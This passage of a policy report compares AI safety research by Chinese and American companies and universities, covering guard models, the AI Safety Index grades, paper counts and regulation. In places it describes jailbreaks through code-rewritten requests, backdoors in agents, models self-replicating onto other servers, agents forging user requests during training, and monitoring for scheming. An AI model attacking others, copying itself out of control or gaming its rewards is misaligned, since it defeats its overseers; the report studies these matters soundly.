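The team then added a score for helpfulness and penalised refusals, though less heavily than unsafe answers. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. The share of answers judged safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1% when the judge was WildGuard, a rival guard model, and from 47.5% to 86.5% when it was a large Qwen model. The team quotes the WildGuard figures in its summary. But with reasoning switched on, the chatbot's score on the knowledge test GPQA fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

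This experiment is closer to alignment research than the rest of the paper because it changes the chatbot instead of filtering what it writes. The experiment still uses the guard's content categories to define good behaviour.

### The papers from Alibaba's other safety team

Two more papers list Alibaba AAIG rather than the Qwen team. *Constructive Security Alignment (CSA)*, a short entry on HyperAI, a website that collects AI research, attributes the method in the first paper to Alibaba's security department, working with Tsinghua and other universities. The entry is weak evidence of who AAIG is, but it is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's account of a two-layered approach, in which both the Qwen team and the Alibaba security team work on safety.

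*Oyster-I* (2025) starts from the observation that many people who ask risky questions mean no harm. A worried parent might ask about an unproven remedy for a sick child. If the model simply refuses, the parent may look for advice somewhere worse. AAIG therefore trained a model to consider how users might react to its answer and steer them towards a safe source of help.

AAIG modelled this as a leader-follower game, in which the chatbot moves first and allows for the user's likely response. The chatbot assesses the type of risk, its severity and the user's intent separately, then looks for the most useful answer that is still safe.

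On AAIG's benchmark for such conversations, Oyster-I scored 0.56 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. On the riskiest questions, AAIG rated 93.9% of Oyster-I's answers safe, compared with 79.0% of GPT-5's. AAIG also reports that Oyster-I scored 92.5 on a jailbreak test, close to the 95.8 of OpenAI's o1. AAIG designed both tests, so the results need an outside check, which is possible because it has released the model, the code and the conversation benchmark.

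*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents another guard model, which AAIG built on Qwen3 and trained on 2.8 million examples. The model's first token gives its verdict, and the probability of that token indicates its confidence. Operators can let the model continue if they want an explanation. They can also add or redefine categories through written instructions, without retraining it.

AAIG used an existing list of 28 categories rather than the Qwen team's. The list has no heading for political falsehoods but includes incitement to riots and "illegal assemblies". The weapons category mentions firearms and explosives. Neither guard paper measures whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or would deceive its developer.

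### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its index in July, using evidence up to 3 June. That edition therefore does not cover the launches of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, or DeepSeek's September paper on reward hacking.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports and outside benchmarks, and sent every company a 35-question survey. The reviewers then graded the domains that matched their expertise, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

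| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F | No |
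| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

The index gives OpenAI a C+ at one point in its text, but a C fits the score, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

Zhipu and Alibaba did best in the current harms domain, where they beat Meta and xAI. That domain relies heavily on benchmarks of harmful answers, which are close to the content safety covered in Alibaba's papers. Both companies failed risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing. Neither they nor DeepSeek had published a safety framework.

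The institute chose nine companies based on their models' ranking on a public leaderboard in April 2026, their continued investment and their region. It did not choose Moonshot or MiniMax, so their lack of a grade is not evidence about their safety work.

### What the institute counted as research

One of the 37 indicators, "Technical AI Safety Research", covers publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. It includes work on interpretability, unlearning, tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for supervising very capable models, but not model cards, papers on hallucinations or research mainly about making models more capable.

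| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Zhipu and DeepSeek, both Chinese, each have a total of zero, as do the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

DeepSeek's zero does not include its safety report on R1, probably because that report supplements a paper that is mainly about capabilities.

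Zhipu's survey answers show more clearly how a company can do safety work without publishing papers about it. Zhipu told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. It believes that models should reason in a way people can follow, and that developers should be careful about training away undesirable reasoning, because a model may learn to hide it. OpenAI raised a similar worry about Astra's chain of thought.

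Zhipu also reported that it formally manages risks from models used only by its own staff, including scheming, cyberattacks and AI research. It said it keeps logs of this use for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal behaviour, and monitors outputs live so that software can edit or replace suspicious ones. The institute credited Zhipu with being more transparent than its Chinese peers and with building some safety research into its products. But Zhipu's survey answers alone don't verify these practices. A paper on the monitoring system could show how often it catches or misses misbehaviour, and other developers could learn from the method.

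The index has no paper count or survey answers for Moonshot or MiniMax. Unlike Zhipu's count of zero, these missing entries leave open whether either company has published standalone safety research.

### Is the count fair to Chinese companies?

The institute took several steps to reduce bias. Its staff applied the same search protocols and standards of evidence to every company. They also gave reviewers a short account of China's laws, technical standards and draft rules, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American habits of voluntary disclosure. The reviewers grade against absolute standards. The panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

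Most of these steps affect how reviewers interpret the evidence, but they cannot add papers that the search missed. There are three reasons to suspect that the search favoured American companies.

First, for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute started with a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled for his website AI Lab Watch. The institute extended his list from July 2025 to May 2026 and added the Chinese companies, xAI and Mistral from its own research. A specialist's existing list is likely to be more complete than a new search, especially for older papers.

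The institute's count favours the American companies because it excludes content safety. Much of Alibaba's work is about harmful content, whereas interpretability and the supervision of advanced models are central to the American companies' research programmes. The 2024 mapping study by Delaney and colleagues also excluded content safety, so it has the same bias. The institute has a good reason for its choice, because it wants to measure preparation for extreme risks, but its count covers only one kind of safety research.

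The third reason is language. A search protocol that relied on English terms would find less of what a Chinese company publishes, even if it were the same for every company. Such a search could miss Alibaba's chapter with CESI and the company's *AI向善行动报告2025*, a November 2025 report on "AI for good". According to Huanqiu's *阿里巴巴发布AI向善行动报告*, the report sets out six values, including reliability, privacy and controllability, and has a preface by Alibaba's chief technology officer. The report is about principles and social uses, so the institute would have had grounds to leave it out even if its staff had read it.

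### Counting Alibaba again

Alibaba's total depends on what counts as safety research. The table applies two definitions to the five publications. The narrow definition covers only publications mainly about frontier risk or detecting misaligned models. The broad definition covers any publication mainly about safety, including content safety and company practice.

| Publication | Alibaba unit | Narrow | Broad |
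| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety chapter with CESI | Not named | No | Yes |
| *Oyster-I* | AAIG | No | Yes |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Qwen team | No | Yes |
| "AI for good" report | Not named | No | Yes, but only loosely |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | AAIG | No | Yes |

The count for the same five publications is therefore zero or five, depending on how strictly safety research is defined. The institute's own definition is somewhere between the strict and the loose one. It requires only that research could plausibly help against large-scale harm, and a reader could argue that a model that resists jailbreaks well meets that requirement.

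The five publications cannot simply be added to the institute's four, because its table does not list titles and some of the five may already be counted. The institute counted two Alibaba papers for 2025 and one for 2026. Including the Qwen3Guard, Oyster-I and YuFeng-XGuard papers on content safety would bring the total to between four, if the institute already counted all three, and seven, if it counted none. Adding the two Chinese-language reports would make it six to nine. These totals are minimums, since Alibaba may have published other work on content safety.

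The broad definition would greatly increase Alibaba's count, to nine publications, which is level with Meta but only about a third of OpenAI's 28. It would also raise the American totals, because the institute's figure of 46 for Anthropic includes none of its system cards.

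## Is Chinese safety research done mainly in universities?

Universities probably lead most of China's published research on frontier risk and alignment. The clearest evidence is a 2024 list by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. The list names 11 groups that had guided a substantial share of the papers, and at least seven belonged to universities. But Shanghai AI Lab, one of the largest contributors, is neither a university nor a company, and many papers have authors from more than one sector.

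### How Concordia AI counts papers and groups

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. The papers covered alignment, resistance to attacks, tests for dangerous abilities, the inner workings of models, and wider risks such as the misuse of AI in science. The average rose from six papers a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 in the next six, for a total of roughly 130.

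Concordia AI counted only research on large general-purpose models and on AI models for science, and it acknowledges that this leaves out many relevant papers on smaller models. The rule probably excludes a larger share of university research than of company research, because a laboratory with few chips has to work with small models.

Concordia AI identified the leading groups by looking at each paper's last two or three authors, who are usually the senior researchers guiding the work. A group made the list if at least one of its researchers was among these authors on three or more papers. This method would include a professor's group if the professor had supervised three students' papers, but leave out a company with ten papers if different people had guided each one.

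This test was stricter than the one Concordia AI had used for its October 2023 list of 13 groups. Concordia AI dropped five of those groups, merged two Tsinghua groups that both worked under Professor Huang Minlie, and added four others. Ten of the resulting 11 groups fall into the following categories.

| Type of institution | Groups |
| --- | --- |
| University | Fudan: natural language processing group |
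| University | Peking: CAISG/PAIR; Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab |
| University | Shanghai Jiao Tong: GAIR; AI Security Lab |
| University | Tsinghua: natural language processing lab; Foundation Model Research Center/CoAI |
| Company | ByteDance's Responsible AI team; Microsoft Research Asia |
| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai AI Lab |

None of the five Chinese companies compared here appears in the table. The two corporate groups provide little evidence about safety research at China's frontier developers, because Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were based in the United States.

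Concordia AI also tried to judge the groups' quality. Eight of the 11 had a leading safety researcher who had received or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked among the most cited 2% in their field. These honours cover a researcher's whole career, so they show that established scientists had taken up safety research, but not that their safety papers were good.

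The list has since grown. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said in *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the organisation's latest report documented around 31 groups that had each published "a few papers" on AI safety. The top five cities were Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Company research may account for part of this spread, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou and Tencent and Huawei in Shenzhen, but all five cities also have universities.

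The number of papers also rose, more than doubling in a year according to Tse's *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2025). When Concordia AI released its next report in July 2026, its database was gaining 50 to 60 papers a month, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. That is between three and four times the rate of spring 2024.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, describes this as more than tenfold growth from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023. Concordia AI's average for most of that year was six a month, which would make the increase eight- to tenfold.

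Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and concluded that universities were still the main source of safety research, followed by companies and by joint projects between the two. This is a well-informed visitor's impression rather than a count, but it agrees with the 2024 list.

Concordia AI advises companies on their safety frameworks, and its staff contributed to Shanghai AI Lab's assessment of frontier risks, so it has some ties to the field it measures. I don't expect these ties to change a simple count of papers much, though they might affect which papers count as relevant.

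### What the groups work on

In the 2024 data, alignment was the most common subject. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University worked on weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model helps improve a stronger one's output. OpenAI has done similar research. Yang has also written about alignment as a social question, since a model may have to serve many people whose values conflict.

Fudan's language group tried an evolutionary approach to teaching agents social norms. A Tsinghua institute argued that an agent must follow the user's intentions, respond to changes in its environment, and respect limits on its own time and money. An agent that books the right flight but spends a week and a thousand dollars on the search would fail the last requirement.

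Shanghai AI Lab did the broadest testing for dangerous abilities. Its 2025 assessment of frontier risks covered more than 20 models in seven areas. Using the same tests on models from many developers is useful because a company's system card usually focuses on its own models.

The laboratory's earlier test set, SALAD-Bench, has more than 200 questions on severe risks, including some on critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. Another test set, FLAMES, tests for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony, so it mixes content safety with alignment.

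A language group at Tianjin University included more speculative risks in its OpenEval tests. The tests check for signs of power-seeking, self-awareness, cooperation with other AI systems, and "reward myopia", a tendency to favour an immediate reward over a later one.

Fudan researchers are best known abroad for *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a paper from December 2024. A model self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself without human help, and people could then no longer stop it by switching off one machine. Such tests measure whether a model can copy itself under conditions that the researchers arrange, not whether models in ordinary use try to do so. Cognitive Revolution compares the paper with work by Palisade Research, an American organisation that had a model break into another server and install itself there.

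Chinese researchers have continued to study self-replication. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* mentions a later paper on quantifying the risk that agents will replicate themselves.

**Attacks on models.** A Tsinghua group called TSAIL worked with the company RealAI to test whether altered images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. TSAIL also built a team of chatbots to attack systems in which several agents work together. The chatbots could target different roles and levels of such a system, where one manipulated agent might pass a harmful instruction to the others.

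Shanghai AI Lab rewrote ordinary requests as computer code. A model may refuse a dangerous question in plain language but answer it when it is written as a programming task. If so, safety training has taught the model to respond to the wording of a request more than to the harm it could cause.

Researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI studied backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Their attacks had substantial success against agents that shop online and agents that use software tools. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor, because testers would have to find the trigger by chance.

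Some of the more recent work concerns robots. In November 2025, a Chinese group showed that attacks on a robot model's inputs could make the model fail. In April 2026, the same group published a partial remedy, STRONG-VLA, which first trained the model to withstand such attacks and then taught it the practical task. The model kept much of its resistance after the second stage.

Concordia AI found few Chinese papers from 2024 on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, partly because much of that research uses models too small to be included in its count. The contrast with the American companies is still considerable, because interpretability was their second most common subject in the study by Delaney and colleagues.

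One of the exceptions came from Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab. Researchers there found that a simple linear method could read information about beliefs from a model's internal activity. They took this as a sign that language models have some "theory of mind", the ability to track what someone believes.

More such work had appeared by 2026. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* starts from the concern that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned. *SafeSeek*, from the same month, tries to find the parts of a model responsible for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests or complying with a jailbreak. Both are the kind of research that one of the American companies might have published.

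### Where does Shanghai AI Lab belong?

Shanghai AI Lab has only one place on the 2024 list, but it accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, according to *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter. The lab has a programme devoted to safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an.

Shanghai AI Lab is also a developer. It trains the InternLM family of models, so it may have an interest in defending them when it publishes safety papers. According to ChinaTalk, all the large state-backed institutions do other work besides safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, built the Emu3.5 model, and CAICT is a very large think tank under the industry ministry.

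There are three reasonable ways to classify the laboratory. The table applies them to the 2024 list.

| Treatment of Shanghai AI Lab | University groups | Share of the 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate, as a state-backed laboratory | At least 7 | At least 64% |
| With universities, as public research | At least 8 | At least 73% |
| With companies, as a model developer | At least 7 | At least 64% |

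Universities lead in every case. However, counting groups understates the problem because it treats a group with three papers the same as one with a tenth of the papers in the database.

How Shanghai AI Lab is classified could make a bigger difference to the number of papers. For example, if universities led 46 of 100 papers, companies 44 and the lab 10, universities would be the largest source but would not have a majority. Counting the lab with universities would give "public research" 56 papers, while counting it with companies would give developers 54. If universities led 60 of the 100 papers, they would have a majority however the lab was classified.

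Judging by the company figures elsewhere, 44 seems far too high for China, so I think it is safer to say that most Chinese safety research takes place outside the companies that sell frontier models. This is true whether we count Shanghai AI Lab as a university, a state institute or something else.

The laboratory is also closely connected to rule-making through its director, Zhou Bowen, who chairs the AI safety group of TC260, a national standards committee. In 2024 he proposed the "45-degree line", the idea that safety should improve at the same pace as capability. He is the last author of *R²AI*, a 2025 paper on making AI systems resistant and resilient. In its opening paragraph, *R²AI* cites work on "guaranteed safe AI" led by David Dalrymple (davidad).

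Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's national counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, as a coalition of existing institutions. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and they saw no sign that it was set up to test frontier models itself. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and CAICT, so counting it as another research group would count some of the same people twice.

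### One paper, several employers

The boundary between universities and companies is also unclear. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, and Tsinghua alumni founded Moonshot. A Zhipu paper is still a company paper, but these ties help explain why the two sides find it easy to work together. Tsinghua and other universities helped Zhipu look for software flaws with GLM-5.3, and Tsinghua worked with Alibaba's security department on a training method.

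Joint work was already common in Concordia AI's 2024 examples. Besides the papers by Peking University with WeChat AI and by Tsinghua with RealAI, Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China studied the misuse of AI in chemistry, built a set of red-teaming questions, and proposed a way to control the risk.

Internships also make it harder to separate university research from company research. A doctoral student may write a paper during an internship of several months at a company, using the company's computers and getting advice from a professor. The student can list the company, the university or both as an affiliation, and that choice determines which institution is credited in a database.

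These five invented papers show how much the answer depends on the counting rule. Each has four authors, and each author has one employer.

| Paper | First author | Second author | Third author | Last author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Company | University | University | University |
| B | University | University | University | University |
| C | University | Company | Company | University |
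| D | State-backed lab | University | University | State-backed lab |
| E | Company | Company | Company | University |

Under fractional credit, each author receives a quarter of a paper. Paper A, for instance, gives universities 0.75 and companies 0.25.

| Counting rule | Universities | Companies | State-backed lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author only | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Last author only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
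| Any author | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fractional credit | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Universities produced 40%, 80%, 100% or 60% of the same five papers, depending on how the papers are counted. The "any author" row adds up to nine because joint papers count more than once.

If the first author of paper A were an intern who chose to list her university, three first authors would be counted as from universities and one as from a company, even though the work would be the same.

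The first author usually does most of the practical work, and the last author usually directs it. Counting a paper for a sector if any of its authors work there shows how widely the sector takes part, but it gives one adviser as much weight as a whole team. Fractional credit is probably the fairest general measure, though it treats all authors' contributions as equal and leaves out who paid for the computers.

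This matters for comparisons between the two countries. Delaney and colleagues credited an American company with a paper if it appeared on the company's website or had a first author from the company. Under that rule, companies in the example would get at least papers A and E. Concordia AI identified leading groups from the last two or three names in the author list. Its rule would find company researchers on papers C and E, but a group needs three papers to qualify.

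Comparing the two studies therefore suggests that safety research comes from companies in the United States and from professors in China, partly because one study was designed to find companies and the other professors. The studies' rules can't explain the whole difference, because in the Future of Life Institute's count Alibaba trails Anthropic by too much for any choice of rules to close the gap.

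### The American split

American companies publish much more safety research than Chinese ones, but they do not produce most of the research in their country either. The Future of Life Institute counted 20 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January and May 2026, or four a month. Labenz asked chatbots to estimate the monthly total for the United States and the rest of the English-speaking world, and the estimates ranged from 50 to a few hundred.

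That estimate is very rough, and I would not use it to compare the two countries. If the total is at least 50, the three companies contribute at most about 8% of the papers. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the institute used a strict definition of safety research and the chatbots may not have.

The same rough calculation for China gives a much smaller figure, about 0.4%. The institute found one paper from Alibaba in those five months and none from DeepSeek or Zhipu, while Concordia AI's database, at 50 papers a month, would have gained about 250. The definitions differ here too, and Concordia AI includes subjects such as watermarks and deepfake detection. Even if the institute missed nine out of ten of the three companies' papers, their share would be only about 4%.

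The United States has many independent non-profits that research AI safety outside universities and frontier developers, such as METR, Palisade Research and Redwood Research. China has few such groups. According to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese universities took up AI safety faster than American universities did, but more slowly than the American non-profits. If so, universities stand out in China partly because safety researchers have few other places to work.

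ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by comparing job prospects. A graduate in San Francisco or London can make a well-paid career of AI safety, while the options in China are mostly a poorly funded doctorate or one of a handful of jobs.

This somewhat affects what people study. Labenz found Chinese academics less speculative than the American safety community and more interested in reliability and the protection of minors. He asked a professor who had published many safety papers whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they did not, and seemed surprised that Americans did. One conversation proves little, but the papers on deception and self-replication show that researchers can keep a sober tone and still study severe risks.

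A new AI safety hub at Tsinghua may bring the two systems closer together. The university's College of AI opened the hub in July 2026, with a European professor among its five founding board members. The hub plans to invite researchers from abroad and send its students to similar centres. Its speakers named Constellation, in Berkeley, and LISA, in London, as models. Labenz understood that the hub's funding came from neither the government nor the university and was probably philanthropic. The hub's papers will presumably still count as Tsinghua's.

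### What can academics study without a company's help?

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test how it responds to dangerous questions, jailbreaks or misleading images. Tsinghua researchers, for example, attacked Bard and GPT-4V without help from Google or OpenAI. But outsiders may not know what caused a refusal. Labenz notes that Chinese chatbots often have a separate monitor that cuts off a sensitive conversation even when the model would have answered. DeepSeek's filter for R1 works in much the same way.

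Open weights solve this problem, because researchers can run the model without the company's filters. They can also examine its internal activity, train it further and test how easily its safeguards can be removed. The company can't withdraw the model halfway through an experiment or replace it with a new version, so other laboratories can repeat the work on the same weights.

Chinese academics are in some ways better placed than American academics to study their own country's best models. A researcher at Peking University can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro and examine its internals. A researcher at Stanford can do this too, but cannot examine the internals of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra unless the model's developer grants special access.

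An investigator might need more than a model's weights. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, the successful teams also had the training data, which academics working with an open-weight model usually lack. The exercise doesn't show how well a team with only the weights would do.

Training is even harder to observe from outside. DeepSeek was watching its own training runs, so it could report that agents had tried to forge user requests. Outsiders with the finished model might provoke similar behaviour, but could not tell when it first appeared or which rewards encouraged it. They also cannot repeat Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with the fully trained version, because Moonshot did not release that version.

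The same goes for models that a company uses internally before release and for records of how millions of people use a chatbot. A university can pay volunteers to talk to a model about their mental health, but only the company can see how often such conversations happen and how they end.

Cost also limits which experiments a laboratory can run. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, too many for an ordinary computer. A well-equipped laboratory can afford to run one on a few thousand test questions, but not to train one from scratch in several different ways, although that would often be the best experiment.

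A project presented at an event around Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 shows the difficulty. Many large models consist of "experts", parts of the network that activate for different inputs. The researchers wanted to confine hazardous abilities to particular experts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. If this worked, a company could publish a model's weights without the parts containing the most knowledge about weapons.

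The American firm AE Studio has worked with Anthropic on a similar method, which steers dangerous knowledge into separate parts of the model during training. Academics can try this on small models, but to find out whether it works on frontier models, they need a developer willing to build it into an expensive training run and risk making the model worse at other things.

Open weights also let foreign researchers study Chinese models. According to Labenz, Palisade used a Chinese open-weight model in its research on self-replication. The company that released the weights made the experiment possible, but none of these counts include that contribution.

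## What explains the difference in what the companies publish?

Law explains much of the difference, because Chinese developers report on safety to regulators while American ones increasingly have to report to the public. But the American companies published safety frameworks and research before any law required them to. Resources, weaker models, state testing and commercial incentives may also matter, though the existing evidence can't distinguish between all of these explanations.

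### What a Chinese developer must file

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them in 2023. They cover public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which would normally include a general chatbot.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer has to register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. The developer does much of the assessment itself. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng described a safety self-assessment that companies complete as part of registration.

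The company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, treats customers fairly, respects people's rights and is reliable. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into 31 categories of risk with numerical thresholds. The standard is formally voluntary, but according to the Future of Life Institute, regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. Penalties under those rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and removal from app stores.

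Severe risks are mostly missing from these requirements. The institute found no national rule or finished standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risk. Ng gives the example of a technical document from February 2024 that advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but set no concrete tests. The first draft of the national standard, published that May, left these risks out.

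A draft standard from Shanghai follows a similar pattern. One article lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous abilities, but a later one requires tests only for help with cyberattacks.

The Chinese government has given severe risks more attention in its guidance. The nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that humans could lose control of AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control political content and will probably continue to do so. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

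A company does not have to publish what it files with a regulator. Zhipu's answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest that its own procedures also favor reporting to the regulator over informing the public. Zhipu reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, but the policy does not provide for a public statement. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although it publishes more of its test results than Zhipu does.

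### What American and European rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report with summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- how far outside evaluators took part
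- what else it did to comply with its framework

These requirements overlap with several questions in the checklist, including which risks the developer tested and whether it involved outsiders. But a short summary could satisfy the law, so SB 53 alone does not explain 200-page system cards.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same wording as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which adds independent audits.

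Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to writing a safety framework before they put a model on the market, and to reporting on each model. The Code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues note that signatories can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act, while other companies must show equivalent compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed, but DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had taken no public position by June 2026.

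### How well does law explain the gap?

The strongest evidence for the legal explanation is that companies tend to publish about the risks their governments ask about. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 and Alibaba's guard models deal mainly with harmful content, as do the Chinese filing rules. The longest chapters in Anthropic's cards cover catastrophic risk, which is also the subject of SB 53.

Legislation also led Anthropic to write a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its scaling policy, that describes how it meets Californian and European requirements. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

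The timing fits this explanation less well. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, the month before the law took effect. None of these laws requires companies to publish research papers, yet the gap in papers is among the largest between the two groups.

Mistral, the French company in the institute's index, is another difficult case because it had published no safety framework by June 2026, even though it is based in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice.

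Law therefore probably sets a minimum, which the three American companies exceed for other reasons. If China required tests for severe risks, Chinese companies would presumably run more of them, though the results might still go only to the regulator. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require both tests for catastrophic risk and company safety frameworks, but a framework would inform outsiders only if the company also had to publish it.

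### What the companies promised voluntarily

Companies in both countries have also made voluntary safety promises. The British and South Korean governments organised the first set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the summit, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. More companies joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to 20.

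A Chinese counterpart to the Seoul text followed in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the effort, and 17 companies signed. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts and finds some identical wording, which suggests that the Chinese drafters used the Seoul text as a model.

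| | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known signatories among the eight companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Zhipu, MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu |
| Testing | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Assess safety before release and keep testing afterwards, including red-teaming |
| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and stop if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | Manage and repair vulnerabilities; no comparable thresholds |
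| What to make public | A safety framework for severe risks | Information on models' capabilities, limitations and risks |

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it requires companies to publish a framework. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three Chinese signatories had done so. But Chinese companies were not the only ones to break this promise, since eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework.

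The Chinese commitment's phrase "information on risks" is much vaguer, and a company could claim to have met the commitment with a paragraph about hallucinations. Singer suggests that the thresholds are missing because the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and fixed limits might have looked too restrictive.

The alliance updated its commitments in July 2025, and five more companies signed. Under the new text, signatories are to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields", a phrase that may refer to catastrophic misuse. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, AI Safety in China reported.

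Publication has lagged behind the promises. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Pledges without penalties produced little disclosure in China and only some elsewhere, which indirectly supports the legal explanation.

### Staff, chips and money

A second explanation is that Chinese companies have too few people and chips for extensive safety work. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Zhipu said its Safety Center had more than ten technical staff. They work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and work against scheming. It gave no headcount, so the answers show a difference in the range of work more clearly than in the number of staff.

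A team as small as Zhipu's would have trouble writing a system card like Anthropic's while also keeping a public chatbot safe. But staffing is partly a choice, since a company that considered safety research more important could hire more people for it.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July. Several people from Chinese companies argued that American export controls on chips leave Chinese developers with less computing power for tests. Some added that companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners.

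The speakers had an interest in getting the controls relaxed, but the argument is plausible for some kinds of work. An agent test that runs for hours and needs many attempts takes computing power that a company could otherwise sell or use for training. Engineers also lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. Graylin heard that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

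A shortage of chips is a much weaker explanation for not publishing results, because a company that has already run a test needs almost no extra computing power to report what it found. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities without releasing the findings.

Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, so money does not explain its record well either. ByteDance is also rich, but its AI team, Seed, had no separate safety department until October 2026.

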